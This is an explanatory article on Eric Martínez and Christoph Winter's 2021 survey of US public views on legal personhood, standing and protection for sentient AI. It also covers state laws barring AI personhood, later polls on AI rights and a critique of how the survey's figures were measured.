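# Eric Martínez on public views about legal protection for sentient AI

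## Who Eric Martínez is and what question he asked

Eric Martínez is a lawyer and cognitive scientist who studies how people write, read and understand the law. In 2021 he and the legal scholar Christoph Winter asked 1,061 adults in the United States whether the law should protect an artificial intelligence if it could feel pleasure or pain. They reported in *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that about a third of respondents would count such an AI as a legal person or let it bring a lawsuit.

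Martínez and Winter use "sentient AI" to mean AI that can feel pleasure or pain. Respondents were asked to suppose such a machine exists, whether or not they believed one does. Many moral philosophers hold that anything that can feel pleasure and pain deserves moral consideration. If the law ought to follow morality on who deserves consideration, then a machine that could suffer would have a claim to legal consideration too, whatever it was made of. Martínez and Winter state this second premise conditionally ("insofar as"), and the conclusion depends on it. Earlier polls had asked the public about rights for robots, and Martínez and Winter had surveyed law professors, but it was still unclear how much legal protection ordinary people would give to a machine that feels.

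Experts also disagree about whether the supposition will come true. In *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), Tony Rost, who runs the advocacy group The Harder Problem, cites a survey of 582 AI researchers. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would have "inner experience" of some kind within ten years was 25 to 30 percent. Inner experience is a looser idea than pleasure or pain, so the figure is only a rough guide. Rost himself thinks no present system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory.

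### Career and other research

Martínez earned a law degree from Harvard in 2019 and a doctorate in cognitive science from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2024. He is a member of the Massachusetts bar. From 2020 to 2024 he was also a research fellow at the Legal Priorities Project, a research organisation that Winter founded and that is now called the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). He has been Earl B. Dickerson Fellow and Instructor in Law at the University of Chicago since 2024, according to the law school's profile *Eric Martínez*, which gives no later post. He remains on LawAI's board as a founding member.

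Much of Martínez's research asks why legal documents are so hard to read. He became interested in the subject as a law student, and at MIT he joined the laboratory of Edward Gibson, a professor of brain and cognitive sciences. He and his colleagues found that the biggest cause is centre-embedding, which means putting a long definition in the middle of a sentence. "The tenant, which term includes any person who occupies the flat with the landlord's consent, shall pay the rent monthly" is a mild example. Two sentences, one defining the tenant and one requiring the rent, would say the same thing. MIT News' *Even lawyers don't like legalese* reports that laypeople remembered about 38 percent of what they read in a legal text and between 45 and 50 percent of a plain English version.

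Gibson first guessed that lawyers no longer notice the difficulty. So the team gave the same task to more than 100 lawyers, who remembered about 45 percent of the legalese and more than 50 percent of the plain version. They did better than laypeople, but they also found the legalese harder. A second group of lawyers rated the plain documents higher in quality and just as enforceable, and said they would rather hire the person who wrote them. These ratings count against the ideas that lawyers write legalese to impress one another and that the content requires it. The remaining explanation was that lawyers reuse old contracts and keep adding clauses.

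In his doctoral thesis, *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Legal Complexity*, Martínez (2024) reported that people who edited an existing legal document wrote no more convolutedly than people who started from scratch. The kind of text mattered more. Laypeople used more legalese when writing an official law than when writing an unofficial legal text of equal conceptual complexity. Martínez traces this to the "performativity" of law. A statute changes what people may do simply by coming into force, and strange syntax may signal this power. He also analysed every law that Congress passed between 1951 and 2022, and concluded that decades of official efforts to simplify legal writing had largely failed. He considers this a problem for legal theory as well as for readers, because doctrines such as fair notice (people must be able to find out what the law forbids) assume that the public can understand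 the text.

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had scored in around the top tenth of test takers on the Uniform Bar Exam, a test for admission to legal practice in the United States. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, asked who those test takers were. The 90th percentile matched a chart from a February sitting in Illinois, and most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July. Compared with a July sitting, the same score of 298 out of 400 was at about the 68th percentile. It was at about the 62nd percentile among first-time takers and about the 48th among people who had passed. On the essays alone, GPT-4 was at about the 15th percentile of those who had passed. The estimates for first-time takers and for those who passed assume that scores follow a normal distribution. Martínez also reproduced the model's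 multiple-choice score, but he had doubts about how the essays had been graded.

GPT-4's results are a poor guide to what AI can do with legal questions in 2026. Marginal Revolution's blog post *Law professors prefer AI over peer answers* reprints the abstract of a study by Alejandro Salinas and colleagues. In the study, sixteen US law professors wrote and answered 40 questions of the kind students ask in contracts courses, then compared human and AI answers without knowing which was which. They preferred the AI answers in about 75 percent of 2,918 comparisons, and flagged 3.5 percent of the AI answers as harmful, against 12 percent of their colleagues' answers. Short answers for students are an easier test than advice to a client with money at stake, but they required essay-like judgments of the sort on which GPT-4 had done worst.

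### Christoph Winter and legal priorities research

At the time of the survey, Winter was an assistant professor of law at ITAM, a university in Mexico City, and a visiting scholar in psychology at Harvard. He now directs LawAI and is Assistant Professor of Law and AI at the University of Cambridge, according to LawAI's profile *Prof Christoph Winter*. He has also advised on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

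Winter's organisation was called the Legal Priorities Project in 2021, and the name described its programme. In an interview that year for the podcast Hear This Idea, *Christoph Winter on the Legal Priorities Project*, he said that legal scholars should choose their research questions deliberately and be open about the assumptions behind the choice. He thought they should look for the biggest problems in the world, rather than the biggest problems within law, and ask what law can do about them. For his own group this meant above all protecting future generations, though he allowed that someone with different assumptions could set different priorities.

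The work could be quite practical. Winter mentioned a study by two colleagues, Renan Araújo and Leonie Koessler, that found 81 constitutions with some protection for future generations. The constitutions of Nigeria and South Sudan provide for funds for future people, but neither country had created one.

A survey about sentient AI fits this programme. Winter worried that future people cannot vote and so have nobody to press their case in a legislature. A sentient AI would be in much the same position, and if many such machines existed, a mistake about their status could be a large one. LawAI has since turned towards AI more generally. In its *2025 Annual Report* (2026), it describes its aim as legal research that serves "security, welfare, and the rule of law" as AI develops, and reports that its core team grew from 20 to 28 people during 2025.

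### Personhood, standing and general legal protection

Whether the law should "protect" a sentient AI could mean several things, and Martínez and Winter asked about three of them separately.

Something has legal personhood if the law recognises it as a holder of rights, powers or duties. It does not need a human body or a mind. Corporations, ships and municipalities all have legal personhood, as Liebman (2026) points out in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*. If a baker sets up a company and the company rents a shop, the company is the tenant. If it cannot pay the rent, the landlord has a claim against the company and ordinarily cannot claim the baker's house.

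Scholars disagree about what legal personhood is. On what Liebman calls the orthodox theory, a legal person is a subject of legal rights or duties, so the law could make almost anything a legal person. On the rival "bundle" theory, personhood is a cluster of separate features, such as having fundamental rights or being liable for harm. The difference matters for AI because lawmakers could make a machine liable for damage without giving it any right against being hurt, and the bundle theory makes it easier to say which features of personhood such a machine would have and which it would lack.

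Standing is the right to bring a claim before a court. If a driver backs into a parked car, the car's owner can sue, but a neighbour who saw it happen and is angry about it cannot, even though the neighbour is also a legal person.

General legal protection, the broadest of the three ideas, is how far the legal system protects a group's rights, interests or well-being by any means. A pet dog has some of this protection. If its owner starves it, a prosecutor can charge him with cruelty. But the dog does not bring the case, and the law still treats it as the owner's property.

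So the law can protect a group without letting it sue. Animal advocates have tried to change this, so far with little success. Liebman cites two cases from 2022, one in the name of a horse in Oregon and the other in the name of an elephant in New York, in which courts had to consider whether an animal can be a legal person. Both courts ruled against the animals. A person could therefore consistently want a strict law against tormenting a sentient AI without wanting the AI to be able to sue.

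### How US law treats AI now

American law treats an AI system as a thing that somebody owns or operates, and several states have passed laws to keep it that way. Idaho was the first. The Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 720* (2022) provides that AI "shall not be granted personhood", and applies the same rule to nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". The bill passed the House by 50 votes to 17 and the Senate by 30 to 5, and took effect on 1 July 2022. The Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) bars governmental entities from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI and ten other categories, including weather and astronomical objects.

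Two more states have passed milder laws. The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361*, from 2023, excludes AI from the definition of "person" in the state's code. Liebman notes that the bill began as an outright ban but legislators amended it, so the law now guides how courts read the word in other statutes and does not forbid personhood as such. Tennessee made a similar change in April 2026, according to the page *HB 849* (2025) on the bill tracker FastDemocracy. Tennessee's definition also excludes algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine".

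More such laws may follow. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, and bills were also pending in Ohio, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri in June, according to The Regulatory Review. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which litigates on behalf of animals, has challenged Utah's law, arguing that it violates the separation of powers. That case was also pending in June.

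The legislators behind these laws have mostly been concerned with things other than machine suffering. Idaho's sponsor, Representative Tammy Nichols, warned her colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, a tree that owns itself and a brothel with robot workers. Oklahoma's sponsor wanted to stop companies from blaming accidents on their software, a more serious concern that applies even to an AI with no feelings. But the statutes in Idaho and Utah make no exception for an AI that can feel, so no court or agency in Utah could recognise one as a person. Rost objects that none of the laws or bills has an expiry date or a procedure for reviewing the science.

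Even Utah's ban covers only personhood. Its wording seems to leave the legislature free to make cruelty to a sentient machine a crime, as cruelty to a dog is, without calling the machine a person. Martínez and Winter collected responses in 2021, before any of these laws existed, and asked about general protection as well as personhood and the right to sue.

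## What the 2021 survey asked and what it found

### Who answered

Martínez and Winter recruited 1,069 adults living in the United States through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Partway through, respondents had to solve a simple multiplication problem to show they were paying attention. Eight got it wrong, which left 1,061. The Legal Priorities Project funded the study.

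The survey used Prolific's "representative sample" option, which is less representative than its name suggests. Prolific says the standard version now matches the national population on age, sex and ethnicity. It does not match on education or income, and it includes only people who sign up for online research.

This can matter a good deal for questions about AI. For *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) gave one questionnaire in late 2024 to 1,510 Prolific users, recruited with the same option, and to 1,099 people from panels that also matched the census on region, education and income. The Prolific users were more liberal, better educated and more familiar with AI. They also expressed less moral concern for AI, and the demographic differences the researchers measured explained only about 4 percent of that gap. If Prolific users differed from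 other Americans in the same way in 2021, Martínez and Winter's figures may understate public sympathy for sentient AI. This is only a guess, because the two studies asked different questions three years apart.

### The questions

The survey asked about nine groups, including people living in the respondent's own country, corporations, animals and people not yet born. Sentient AI was also on the list, with the note "capable of feeling pleasure and pain, assuming its existence".

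Respondents first rated, on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("as much as possible"), how much their country's legal system protects each group's welfare and how much it *should*. Welfare meant the group's rights, interests or well-being in a broad sense. Martínez and Winter wanted the rating of current protection as a baseline, to see whether people thought a group should get more protection than it gets now. They did not expect laypeople to know the law, and they did not treat this rating as evidence of what the law does.

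The questions about personhood and standing came later, on a separate screen. For personhood, respondents had to decide which categories include at least some "persons", insofar as the law should protect the rights, interests or well-being of "persons". For standing, they had to decide which groups the law should allow to sue, even if only in some cases. For each group they could choose "reject", "lean against", "lean towards" or "accept". They could also answer that it depends, that the question was unclear, that they did not know enough, that there was no fact of the matter, or "other".

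Martínez and Winter counted "lean towards" and "accept" as endorsement, and calculated endorsement as a percentage of all answers, including noncommittal ones. For example, if 33 people out of 100 accept or lean towards an idea, 50 reject it or lean against it, and 17 answer that it depends, endorsement is 33 percent but only 50 percent are opposed. The article does not break down the answers that were not endorsements, so a figure of 33 percent for sentient AI does not mean that 67 percent were opposed.

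The personhood question is also worded a bit awkwardly. It puts "persons" in quotation marks and leaves respondents to work out whether the word has its legal or everyday meaning. In law every corporation is a person, yet only 54 percent of respondents endorsed personhood for corporations. The figure for unions was 75 percent, perhaps because a union consists of people and so "includes" some persons in the everyday sense. About 9 percent of answers did not endorse personhood even for humans in the respondent's own country, which gives some idea of how much noise or confusion there is in the other figures.

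### The results

The table lists the published averages and percentages in order of desired protection. The last two columns are calculated from the averages by subtraction and division.

| Group | Perceived protection (0–100) | Desired protection (0–100) | Personhood endorsed | Standing endorsed | Desired minus perceived | Desired divided by perceived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans in the jurisdiction | 61.89 | 93.65 | 90.65% | 90.60% | 31.8 | 1.5 |
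| Environment | 40.38 | 84.80 | 54.04% | 60.50% | 44.4 | 2.1 |
| Non-human animals | 40.75 | 73.00 | 48.12% | 47.68% | 32.3 | 1.8 |
| Humans in the near future (up to 100 years) | 34.42 | 70.03 | 64.09% | 43.80% | 35.6 | 2.0 |
| Humans outside the jurisdiction | 38.57 | 67.75 | 80.16% | 71.25% | 29.2 | 1.8 |
| Unions | 50.16 | 67.74 | 74.59% | 82.23% | 17.6 | 1.4 |
| Humans in the far future (over 100 years) | 24.87 | 63.03 | 61.75% | 41.40% | 38.2 | 2.5 |
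| Sentient AI | 23.78 | 49.95 | 33.39% | 34.87% | 26.2 | 2.1 |
| Corporations | 79.70 | 48.05 | 53.99% | 66.67% | −31.7 | 0.6 |

Sentient AI came last on both personhood and standing, and it differed significantly from every other group on both measures. The 95 percent confidence intervals are narrow, running from about 31 to 36 percent for personhood and from 32 to 38 percent for standing. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) reported a similar result in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*. In their nationally representative 2023 survey, which used different wording, 38 percent of US adults supported legal rights for sentient AI.

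Respondents also thought that the law protects sentient AI less than any other group on the list, although the difference between AI and far-future humans was small enough to be chance. The level of protection they wanted for AI was about double what they thought it had, but still lower than for every other group except corporations, which were about two points below AI. Corporations were the only group that respondents wanted the law to protect less, and the cut would be steep.

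Respondents disagreed widely about sentient AI, so the average of 50 does not mean that most of them chose a number near 50. The width of the confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 31 points, slightly more than the 29 or so that would result from answers spread evenly over the whole scale. Many respondents must therefore have wanted either very little protection or a great deal. The same calculation for humans in the jurisdiction gives about 13 points, because nearly everybody gave a high rating.

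### Political differences

Respondents placed themselves on a seven-point scale from "strongly conservative" to "strongly liberal", with "centrist" in the middle. Liberals wanted significantly more legal protection for sentient AI than conservatives did and were significantly more likely to count some of it as persons. The two groups did not differ significantly on standing.

For personhood, Martínez and Winter report a coefficient of 0.098 for each step towards the liberal end of the scale. The coefficient is in natural log odds, where the odds are the number of people who endorse personhood divided by the number who do not. The two ends of the scale are six steps apart, so the odds of endorsement among strong liberals were about 1.8 times the odds among strong conservatives (*e* to the power of 6 × 0.098). Given the standard error, the ratio could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.7.

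This is a moderate difference. If a third of centrists endorsed personhood, an odds ratio of 1.8 would mean that about 27 percent of strong conservatives and about 40 percent of strong liberals did. Endorsement was therefore probably a minority view even among strong liberals.

The article seems to misreport the size of the political difference in desired protection. It gives a coefficient of 47.92. If that were the effect of one step on the political scale, strong liberals would have rated AI about 288 points higher than strong conservatives, on a scale that has only 100 points. The number is probably the intercept of the regression, which here would be the predicted rating for a centrist. A centrist rating of 48 would fit well with the overall average of 50. The printed p-value (0.0000149) also suggests that 47.92 is not the political effect, since a coefficient 43 times as large as its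 standard error would have a far smaller p-value. Martínez and Winter had already given the same figure in their working paper of October 2021, so the journal did not introduce the error. The direction of the effect is clear enough. The text doesn't show its size, but it should be possible to recalculate it from the data, which are online.

Martínez and Winter suggest that empathy plays a smaller part in judgments about who may sue than in judgments about personhood or protection. They base this on earlier research in which liberals extended empathy to a wider range of beings. The conjecture is reasonable, but the evidence is thin, because a significant result on personhood and a non-significant one on standing do not by themselves show that politics matters more for one than for the other. To show that, they would have had to compare the two effects directly.

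### The case that the public rejects legal status for sentient AI

Martínez and Winter call their results "somewhat of a mixed picture". One reading is that most Americans do not want sentient AI to have any legal status of its own.

The questions set a low bar, since respondents only had to agree that *some* sentient AI might be a person, or that it should be able to sue in *some* possible case. They were also told to assume that the AI existed and could feel, so doubts about machine consciousness should not have counted against it, though people may find that hard to suppose. Two thirds of answers still fell short of endorsement. Almost twice as many respondents would let a corporation sue as would let a sentient AI, although corporations have no feelings. More would also give the right to people who won't be born for another century, and who cannot appear in court, than to sentient AI.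 AI did better on general protection but was still 13 points behind far-future humans, the group ranked just above it.

Martínez and Winter conclude in their abstract that the public does not, on the whole, favour legal protection for AI. In *Should Robots Have Standing?*, their introduction to the collection that included the survey, Gunkel, Gerdes and Coeckelbergh (2022) similarly wrote that most respondents did not, at least for now, favour legal protections for intelligent artefacts. Gunkel had edited the survey article for the journal, and Gerdes had reviewed it.

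Both summaries go too far, though. Only minorities endorsed personhood and standing, but this does not show that most people oppose legal *protection*. The survey asked about protection separately, and the average answer was halfway up the scale. Martínez and Winter themselves write later in the article that participants "were in favor of increasing legal protection for sentient AI".

### The case that the public wants more protection by other means

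The alternative is to take the protection ratings at face value. The average respondent rated the law's current protection of sentient AI at about 24 and the protection it should provide at about 50. On this reading, people want the law to protect sentient AI considerably more, but without making it a person or letting it sue.

People can coherently want the law to protect a group without granting it personhood or standing. Respondents gave animals a desired protection rating of 73, higher than their rating for foreigners, but fewer than half endorsed personhood or standing for animals. The law already treats dogs in roughly this way. Respondents wanted less protection for corporations than for any other group, yet two thirds would let corporations sue. People evidently distinguish protection from legal status, so we can infer little from a low score on personhood about how much protection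 they want.

Martínez and Winter grant that the low rating for desired protection suggests that people consider AI less important than animals, the environment or future generations. But respondents wanted AI to have about twice as much protection as they thought it had, a higher ratio than for nearly any other group. Martínez and Winter infer that people see the protection of AI as "at least somewhat important and perhaps even more neglected" than that of other neglected groups. They leave open whether public opinion ought to guide the law, but think that if it should, the results would call for reforms that raise protection "well beyond the current level". Because most respondents did not endorse personhood or standing, the reforms would have to use "other mechanisms not directly explored in this study".

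Both readings could be correct. The claim that people see AI as unusually neglected is more doubtful, because it depends on how one measures neglect.

### Is the gap for sentient AI unusually large?

In their closing paragraph, Martínez and Winter write that the "difference" between desired and perceived protection was higher for AI than for "virtually any other group", but they had tested the ratio. The difference for AI is 26 points, the seventh largest of nine, ahead of only unions and corporations. The environment has the largest, at 44 points. Even humans in the respondents' own country, who were already the second most protected group, have a larger difference than AI, at 32 points.

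Part of AI's advantage on this measure comes from arithmetic rather than from people's views about AI, because ratios favour groups that start low. A rise from 24 to 50 roughly doubles a group's rating, while the same 26-point rise from 60 increases it by less than half. The scale also stops at 100, which limits the ratio for groups that start high. Humans in the jurisdiction started at 62, so the ratio of their averages would have been only 1.6 even if every respondent had wanted the maximum for them. The ratio for unions could not have reached 2.1 either.

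The same problem comes up in public health. *Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities*, which compared 43 low- and middle-income countries, found that ratios between poor and rich people's outcomes tended to be higher where the outcome's overall level was lower.

Subtraction also has a bias, because a group that starts high has less room to rise. This should favor AI, which started lowest and had 76 points of room. But the increase for AI was about a third of the room available, compared with about three quarters for the environment and more than four fifths for humans in the jurisdiction. Ranked by this share, AI comes eighth, just below unions and above only corporations.

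Even the ratio does not clearly set AI apart. Dividing the group averages gives 2.1 for both AI and the environment, 2.0 for near-future humans, and 2.5 for far-future humans. Yet Martínez and Winter report that AI's mean ratio was significantly higher than that of seven of the eight other groups, including the environment, and about equal to that of far-future humans. This is probably because they calculated a ratio for each respondent and then averaged the ratios, which can give a very different answer. If one person rates current protection at 1 and desired protection at 50, and another rates both at 50, their individual ratios are 50 and 1, which average 25.5, but the ratio of their average ratings is only about 2. A few people who rate current protection near zero can therefore greatly affect the result. A current protection rating of exactly zero gives no ratio, and Martínez and Winter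 do not explain in the article how they handled those answers.

The low baseline rating of 24 is hard to interpret because respondents were rating how well the law now protects something that, as far as most of them knew, did not exist. The rating could easily have been lower. If it had been 10 and the desired rating had stayed the same, the ratio of desired to current protection would have been 5 instead of 2.1, and the difference would have been 40 points instead of 26. Both measures depend on respondents' guesses about current protection, but the ratio depends on them more.

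The choice of measure affects claims about other groups too. Martínez and Winter used the same data, along with their survey of law professors, in *Is Legal Longtermism Common Sense?* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), where they argued that the public already agrees that law should protect people in the far future. They wrote that the gap between desired and current protection was higher for far-future humans than for any other group. Among lay respondents, this is true if the gap is measured as the ratio of the two averages, but the environment has a larger gap than far-future humans if one average is subtracted from the other.

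The data support a modest version of the claim that people want more protection for sentient AI. On average, respondents wanted it to have more protection than they thought it had. But they wanted more for every group except corporations, and the increase for AI was smaller than the average of about 33 points for the other seven. Some of the increase for AI may just reflect a general feeling that the law should do more for everybody. It is also unclear what respondents had in mind, because the survey did not mention any particular form of protection besides personhood and standing. A person who gave AI a 50 might have wanted a ban on cruelty, an inspector for AI companies, or a rule against building such machines.

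## Whether people treat the capacity to feel as a ground for legal rights

Liberals and conservatives alike were less willing to protect sentient AI than to protect animals, the environment or future generations. Martínez and Winter inferred from this that laypeople do not consider the capacity to feel pleasure and pain "sufficient to hold legal rights". Their abstract can be read as a stronger claim, because it describes ordinary ideas of legal status as "not based on a mere capacity to feel pleasure and pain".

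People could treat the capacity to feel as a reason for legal rights without thinking it is enough, just as experience helps a job applicant without guaranteeing the job. There is fairly good evidence that people do not think it is enough, but the evidence that it doesn't matter to them is poor, and later surveys mostly suggest that it does.

### What might ground a legal right

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote that the question about animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. Peter Singer built his case for animals on the same idea in the 1970s. On his account, a stone has no interests because nothing we do to it can make it suffer, but a mouse has an interest in not being kicked down the road. Gunkel and colleagues call the capacity to suffer the standard benchmark for questions of moral and legal standing, and trace many animal welfare laws to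 it. A machine that could suffer would also meet this benchmark.

According to Martínez and Winter, other scholars, namely Lawrence Solum, Bert-Jaap Koops and his co-authors, and Migle Laukyte, think legal personhood should depend on autonomy and the capacity to act. One argument for such a view is that legal persons usually have duties as well as rights. They have to keep their contracts and pay for the damage they cause, and a creature that can only feel can do neither. But babies are legal persons, although they cannot sign a contract or be held responsible for what they do. The law gives them guardians, and it could presumably do the same for a machine.

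According to Martínez and Winter, Sylwia Wojtczak proposes that personhood should depend on presence and participation in social life. This fits companies, which hire people and rent shops without feeling anything. *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?* (De Graaf, Hindriks and Hindriks, 2022) describes a related "social-relational" approach to morality, in which a robot's standing depends on how people relate to it and not on its inner properties. A robot that had spent ten years with a family might then have a claim that an identical robot still in its box did not.

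Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued in 2017 against making AI a legal person. A draft report in the European Parliament had suggested that the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons", and they worried that nobody could hold such persons to account. If a delivery firm's robot were a legal person and ran somebody over, the victim might have to sue the robot, which has no money and would not be deterred by prison, while the firm kept its profits. *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (Lima, Kim and colleagues, 2020) mentions one proposed remedy, letting robots own assets so that courts can fine them. But the liability argument does not address whether it would be wrong to hurt a machine that feels.

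### What the scores for animals show

The answers about animals are the best evidence that people do not treat the capacity to feel as enough for legal rights. Hardly anybody doubts that a dog can feel pain, so respondents did not have to imagine that animals have feelings. Yet only 48 percent endorsed personhood for animals, compared with 54 percent for corporations, 54 percent for the environment and 75 percent for unions, none of which has feelings of its own.

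The wording of the personhood question may have helped unions and corporations, which consist of people. But it does not explain why the environment ranked above animals, since the survey's examples of the environment were rivers, trees and nature itself. Animals also ranked below all three groups on the question about the right to sue, which did not have this wording.

The problem with that question is different, because the answers probably also reflect how practical it would be for each group to bring a case. Unions and corporations already go to court, and it is easy to picture them doing so. Only 41 percent of respondents would let people of the far future sue, although those people will certainly be able to feel. Practical difficulty probably lowered the score for animals as well.

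Animals scored much higher on general protection, so the capacity to feel may matter more to people's views on protection than to their views on personhood or lawsuits.

The rival theories don't fit the answers any better. A river cannot act autonomously or take part in social life, yet more than half of respondents endorsed personhood for the environment. The five groups that scored highest on personhood were all humans or, in the case of unions, associations of humans. Being human seems to predict the answers better than feeling or autonomy does, although corporations, which also consist of humans, ranked only seventh.

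### Did respondents accept that AI could feel?

Respondents in 2021 had to assume that sentient AI exists, but those who thought it impossible may have answered about the machines they knew instead.

Later surveys give some idea of how many people this might affect. Pauketat and colleagues' Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey has polled Americans since 2021. In its nationally representative sample from late 2024, 35 percent thought sentient AI was possible, 25 percent thought it was not, and 40 percent were unsure. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 825 US adults in May 2024, along with the 582 AI researchers whose forecasts Rost cites. A quarter of the US adults thought there was at least a 70 percent chance that no AI would ever have subjective experience.

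If a quarter of the respondents in 2021 rejected the assumption and none of them endorsed personhood for sentient AI, endorsement among the rest would have been about 45 percent instead of 33. That is still a minority, but it is close to the 48 percent for animals. Disbelief could therefore account for most of the gap between AI and animals, though it can't explain why endorsement for animals was so low.

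### AI with and without feelings

The most serious gap in the 2021 survey is the lack of a question about AI that cannot feel. Respondents might have given personhood to 10 percent fewer machines of that kind, or to none, and either result would show something about how much feeling matters to them that we cannot learn from a single score for sentient AI.

Dreksler and colleagues did compare AI with subjective experience to AI without it. They asked the same people whether society should protect the welfare of various groups, including both kinds of AI, for the groups' own sake. They defined welfare almost exactly as Martínez and Winter had. The table gives the share who agreed somewhat or strongly.

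| Group whose welfare society should protect | US public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 96% | 98% |
| Animals | 91% | 91% |
| The environment | 91% | 90% |
| Business corporations and organisations | 49% | 47% |
| AI with subjective experience | 43% | 46% |
| AI without subjective experience | 22% | 12% |

Support among the public was about twice as high for AI with subjective experience as for AI without it, and among researchers it was almost four times as high. This suggests that people treat the capacity to feel as relevant. Other things seem to matter too, since AI with subjective experience scored 48 points lower than animals, while the environment, which feels nothing, scored as high as animals.

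One weakness of the comparison is that subjective experience is broader than sentience, because it includes seeing and hearing as well as pleasure and pain. Another is that people who answer both questions may think they are supposed to give different answers. An experiment could avoid this second problem by asking one group about AI that feels and another about AI that does not.

Psychologists have run experiments closer to that design, but on morality rather than law. Ladak, Harris and Anthis review two in *Features of Moral Consideration for Artificial Entities*. In one, participants gave artificial entities higher moral standing when they were described as able to feel. In the other, participants were less likely to sacrifice entities described this way in a moral dilemma.

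Ladak and colleagues then ran a larger experiment of their own with 1,163 people. Each participant judged 26 imaginary machines that varied at random on 11 features, such as how autonomous the machine was, whether it had a human-like body and whether it tried to avoid damage. Because the features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one affected people's view that harming the machine would be wrong. All 11 had some effect, and the capacity to express emotions and the capacity to make moral judgments had the largest effects.

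People seem to respond to signs of feeling and to signs of good character. The evidence on feeling warrants some caution, because the researchers deliberately described behaviour rather than inner states, and a machine can express sadness without being sad.

De Graaf and colleagues asked more directly about reasons. They gave 439 people in the United States, Europe and Asia a list of 21 possible reasons for granting robots rights, and told them to assume that robots had each capacity listed. Based on the answers, the reasons fell into two main groups. The "compassion" reasons included pain, pleasure and feelings, as well as having a conscience and acting independently. The "cognition" reasons included language, learning and memory. On a seven-point scale, people found the compassion reasons mildly convincing on average (4.6) and the cognition reasons mildly unconvincing (3.7).

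The same researchers examined which beliefs about future robots correlated with support for "sociopolitical" rights, such as voting and owning property. They divided respondents into three groups by their general outlook on robots. In the largest group, of 245 people, only the belief that robots would have emotions predicted support. In the other two groups, one enthusiastic about robots and one sceptical, the main predictor was the belief that robots would be able to think. These correlations do not show that either belief causes people to support rights, but they suggest that people differ in their grounds for supporting them, which an average for the whole public would hide.

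### Reasons to refuse rights to a machine that feels

A person can believe that a machine's suffering matters and still not want the machine to have rights. *AI rights will divide us*, an essay that the psychologist Lucius Caviola has since revised, describes two likely reasons. Companies would lose a lot of money if the AI systems that worked for them owned themselves, and an AI with the right to act freely might be harder to control.

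The 2023 AIMS results are consistent with this. About 71 percent of Americans agreed that sentient AI deserve to be treated with respect, but only 38 percent supported legal rights for them, and 69 percent supported a ban on sentient AI. The first and last figures are so large that many people must hold both views. The two are compatible, since one reason to ban machines that can suffer is to prevent their suffering.

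Fear is another reason, and these surveys can't separate the two. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, 59 percent of the public thought AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it, and 14 percent disagreed. Support for a ban also depends a lot on who answers and how the question is worded. In late 2024, Pauketat and colleagues found that 66 percent of their nationally representative sample supported a ban on developing sentient AI, compared with 57 percent of their Prolific sample. Only 31 percent of the public in the Dreksler survey, which also used Prolific, agreed that governments should ban AI with subjective experience.

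Martínez and Winter did not ask respondents for their reasons. Some who did not endorse personhood may have thought that the capacity to feel gives a machine no claim to legal rights. Others may have thought that it does, but that the dangers or burdens of granting those rights outweigh the claim.

### Other polls on rights for AI

The most recent poll, Verasight's *Americans who use AI for mental health divide over legal rights* (September 2025), found that 38 percent of respondents thought some very advanced AIs should have limited rights, 8 percent thought they should eventually have rights similar to those of humans, 34 percent thought no AI should have legal rights, and 20 percent were not sure. But it covered only 353 people, all of whom had used AI for mental health or emotional support and may well be fonder of AI than other Americans. The question was also about how advanced the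 AI was, not whether it could feel. The poll is therefore weak evidence about whether opinion has changed since 2021.

Dreksler and colleagues asked about several kinds of rights for an AI that respondents were confident had subjective experience. Among the public, 48 percent agreed that the law should protect such an AI from harm and mistreatment, and 28 percent disagreed. For civil and political rights, 36 percent were in favour and 48 percent against. This supports interpreting the 2021 results as showing that people want to protect sentient AI without giving it the legal status of a human. People were much more supportive of giving it duties than rights, and 77 percent thought it should be accountable for its actions.

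The 38 percent support for legal rights in AIMS is not comparable with the 33 percent who endorsed personhood in 2021, so the difference should not be read as a rise. "Legal rights" is a looser idea than personhood, and might mean only a right not to be tortured. The percentages may also be calculated differently. AIMS percentages generally exclude people with no opinion, whereas Martínez and Winter included noncommittal answers. If 12 percent of their respondents gave such answers, excluding them would raise the 33 percent to 38.

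Before the 2021 survey, Lima and colleagues surveyed 1,270 US users of Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. They asked about 11 possible rights for AI programs and robots, without saying that these could feel. On average, respondents opposed ten of the rights, including the right to sue and be sued, but not the right against cruel treatment. Respondents did not necessarily think robots could suffer. The researchers took that right from the work of Kate Darling, who argues, following Kant on animals, that people who are cruel to robots may become cruel to one another.

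Respondents then read a few short cards, for about a minute and a half on average, and answered again. One group read about non-human legal persons, such as corporations and the Whanganui River in New Zealand. Their support for AI rights rose by 0.41 points on a five-point scale, and their support for the right to sue and be sued rose by 0.60. Another group read about humans who had fewer rights than others, such as slaves and children, and their support rose by only 0.13. Every group read something that leaned towards AI rights, so some of the change may come from people guessing what the researchers wanted to hear. The difference between the two groups is therefore a better estimate of the effect of the river and corporation examples.

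Average opinion did not change from opposition to support for any right. Still, some of the opposition seems to rest on the mistaken belief that only humans can be legal persons, a belief unrelated to whether a machine can feel. The respondents in 2021 saw corporations on the same list as sentient AI, but nobody told them that corporations are already legal persons.

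## How much public opinion should count beside that of legal scholars

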